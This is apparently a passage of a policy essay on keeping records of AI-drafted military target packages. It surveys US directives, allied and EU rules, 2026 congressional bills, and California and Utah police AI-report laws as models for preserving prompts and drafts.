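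These policies formally remain in place, according to Just Security, but the department has drastically cut the resources for carrying them out since early 2025. Congress wrote the Pentagon's civilian protection centre into law, so the department can reduce its staff but can't abolish it on its own. The duty to assess every report achieves little where a headquarters has only one person left to do it.

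Timing is a bigger problem for machine-drafted files. The staff forecast two deaths at the workshop and two people died, so nothing looks wrong that night. Suppose a journalist finds out four months later that the mechanics had been repairing buses. If the drafting tool deletes its history after 30 days, the commander can obey both policies, order an investigation the same afternoon, and still find no drafts to preserve.

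### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current public text (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and for "traceable" AI with auditable methods and design documents.

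This is mostly about how engineers build a system rather than about records. A company could hand over its design documents, data sources and test results without having kept any prompts from the night of a strike. An auditor could then learn how the search tool was supposed to treat dates, but not that it had dropped a date from the workshop entry.

The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". One could argue that Maven is part of a weapon system, because a user can pick a target and order the strike in the same program, and because the directive counts software that cues targets to an operator as a semi-autonomous function. The argument is much weaker for a tool that only drafts the file. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the directive's definitions over replacing them. For strike files, the important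 update would be to specify whether the directive covers software that influences an attack without controlling a weapon.

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it. In mid-August the official index still listed the January 2023 version, and it is unclear whether a new one has come out since.

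The memorandum has no rule on logs or drafts, though parts of it could help an investigator. It defines "controllability" partly as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes, which is hard to do without some kind of log. It orders a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, also within 90 days. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce that, the government should know when a supplier has changed the model behind a drafting tool, but nobody would have to record the model's version in the workshop file.

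In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that the operator and the commanders above them, not the software, are accountable for whether the military uses an AI tool lawfully. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it makes records of what the operator saw more important, because an army that holds a captain responsible for accepting a draft needs to know which draft it was.

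### Labels on AI-generated intelligence

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite imagery for the US government. In 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency had begun to put a standard label on intelligence products that software had generated with no human involvement.

That would warn a targeting analyst who opens such a product, but if a drafting tool copies a sentence from it into a target package without the label, the package's reader will not see the warning. A label also works best when a product is either wholly automated or not automated at all. People and a model both wrote parts of the workshop file, so "AI-generated" on its cover would be only partly true, and a commander who saw it on every file would soon stop noticing it.

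### Allied and European rules

Britain's rules cover more software than Directive 3000.09. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including tools that support decisions. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation and requires teams to assess and document risks throughout a system's life. A British drafting tool would therefore need a risk assessment, and a good one might identify missing dates as a risk. But the assessment would describe the tool in general, and an investigator would also need a record of what the tool did in the workshop case.

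In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, people should be able to appropriately understand and review AI applications, with checks by NATO or its members. A member could cite the principle to justify keeping every prompt and draft, but the wording is too vague to require keeping any of them.

The European Union's AI Act has more precise rules on records, but Article 2 excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to log events automatically, and organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A rejected applicant may therefore have a better legal claim to a log than a family living next to a military target. European governments had a serious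 reason for the exclusion, since defence is mainly a national responsibility, but few of them have published equally detailed rules for military AI.

### The bills in Congress

Several bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would require records. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* has the broadest wording. Section 3(c)(6) would require "logging, auditability, and record-retention mechanisms" sufficient for oversight, investigation and after-action review. Before the military used a high-consequence AI application in operations, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or an official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense would have to confirm in writing that these mechanisms existed. Such applications include AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, which should cover the workshop tool.

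| Provision | What the military would have to keep | Would it cover the workshop tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand's bill, section 3(c)(6) | Logs and records sufficient for an investigation | Very probably |
| Senator Mark Kelly's bill, section 3(b)(5) | Records relating to targeting decisions | Unclear, since the bill is mainly about weapon systems |
| Senator Adam Schiff's bill, section 6(f)(4) | Repositories of incidents and system failures | Unclear, for the same reason |
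| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Target selection data and logic, plus a repository of incidents | Probably, if drafting a target package counts as use in targeting |
| House defence bill, section 1524 | Whatever the Pentagon decides makes a system auditable and traceable | Yes, if the tool materially influences decisions about force |

The two defence bills matter most, because Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, while stand-alone bills often fail to pass. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9. Although the bill included his amendment, Senator Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran.

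*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists a duty to keep records of "target selection data and logic" among the Senate committee's requirements. "Data" is fairly clear, and for the workshop it should include the single source report and the imagery entry with its date. "Logic" could mean the code that ranked the target, the reasons in the model's output, or the staff's reasons. An army could therefore satisfy the rule by saving the explanation the model generated, even if it is incomplete.

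The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI used in planning, target development, weapon choice and recommendations to attack. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change." He said that human planning involves many specialists who check one another, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer. The House provision fits a drafting tool best, but it leaves the details to the Pentagon.

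Just Security compared the bills and found little guidance on what information the military must retain to reconstruct a decision made with AI. None of the record-keeping provisions in the table mentions prompts or rejected drafts. Section 3(c)(6) of Gillibrand's bill sets no retention period, and an application could meet it with a log of final outputs if the approving official thought that was enough.

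Incident repositories would probably not record the workshop error either. The Senate committee's version would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Somebody might report a near miss if the judge advocate notices the old date and stops the strike, but if nobody notices, the software will appear to have worked and no one will have an incident to report. Just Security adds that few of the bills specifically require reports on civilian harm or on people relying too much on a machine, and that none deals with investigations after AI has contributed to a strike that harmed civilians.

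People also disagree about whether such rules belong in a statute. The scholar Zaza Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated six months later. That is a good reason to keep test scores and model types out of a statute. It is a weaker objection to a rule on keeping prompts and drafts, because investigators will still want to know what an officer asked for after the model has been replaced.

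Someone would also have to check compliance. The Senate version relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to judge whether these systems work in realistic conditions, but Liang notes that the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The department also may not want to enforce the rules broadly, since Field (2026) sees both defence bills as attempts to limit the Pentagon's power over policy in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*.

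None of these provisions appears to have become law by early December 2026. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the defence bill. House and Senate negotiators must agree on one text, which usually comes to a vote in December or January. They could keep the House's flexible wording, the Senate's more detailed list, or parts of both.

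### What police departments have to keep

Police departments adopted AI drafting because officers spend hours on paperwork, and armies adopted it for a similar reason. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, released Draft One in 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a report. The officer fills in marked gaps, edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and copies it into the department's records system.

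In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep the model's original draft. An Axon product manager had said at an industry event that the company chose this deliberately to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Without the original draft, nobody could later tell whether a false statement in the final report came from the model or the officer, and an officer caught in a contradiction could blame the software.

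California responded with SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires police agencies to have a policy under which a report written wholly or partly with AI meets four conditions:

- The report discloses the use of AI and names the program.
- The officer signs to verify that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency keeps the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
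- An audit trail identifies who used the AI and which video and audio recordings went into the report.

Utah's SB 180, which took effect earlier, in May 2025, requires less. A police report made with generative AI must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read it and checked its accuracy. Departments don't have to keep the draft, so if a report turns out to be wrong, the certification identifies a responsible officer but doesn't show what that officer changed.

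There is little public evidence yet on how well departments comply. Before California's law took effect, the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked police for records and found that many agencies could not readily list which reports officers had written with Draft One's help. Without a way to find those reports, it is difficult to audit compliance with even a good disclosure rule.

Some errors are easy to catch. When police in Heber City, Utah, tested AI report-writing software, it wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, were more worried about plausible mistakes. In 2024 they told police not to submit AI-drafted reports, partly because an officer might certify a narrative without noticing a small error. The phrase "recent imagery" is a small error that a reviewer could miss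 in the same way.

### Applying the police rules to strike files

Most of California's rules would be technically feasible on a classified network. Keeping the first draft would reveal if a judge advocate's first draft found a strike unlawful and the fourth found it lawful, although the second and third drafts could still be lost. An army would need to define "first draft" carefully. Otherwise, a judge advocate could close the program, open a new request and call the next answer the first draft.

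The audit trail would be even more useful. In California, it links a police report to the recordings it was based on. In the workshop case, it would link the draft to the imagery entry, where an investigator would find the date within a minute. This would show that the army had the date, though not whether the search tool or the model had lost it.

The signature requirement suits target packages less well. A police officer was usually at the scene and can check the report against memory, so the officer can reasonably swear that the facts are true. Neither the commander nor the captain has seen the workshop. If they certified that its mechanics repair rocket launchers, they would be claiming knowledge they don't have, as the foreclosure signers did. They could honestly certify something narrower, such as that they opened the source report and read the date on the image.

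Police records also have readers who want to find mistakes. A defence lawyer can ask for the first draft and compare it with the camera footage, and prosecutors must hand over evidence that helps the accused. No one does this for the people who died at the workshop. Their families could file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government can withhold classified documents and drafts less than 25 years old that reveal its internal deliberations. An army would have to appoint its own reader, such as an inspector general with the right clearances. The inspector could pull fifty strike files every quarter, including some that nobody has complained about, and compare each first draft with the approved text and the sources.

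Under a less noticed part of the California law, an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement unless it becomes the official report. The same rule would suit an army well. A captain could ask the model for the weakest point in the case for striking the workshop without having to answer for the reply as if they had written it. An investigator could still ask the captain what they did after reading the reply.
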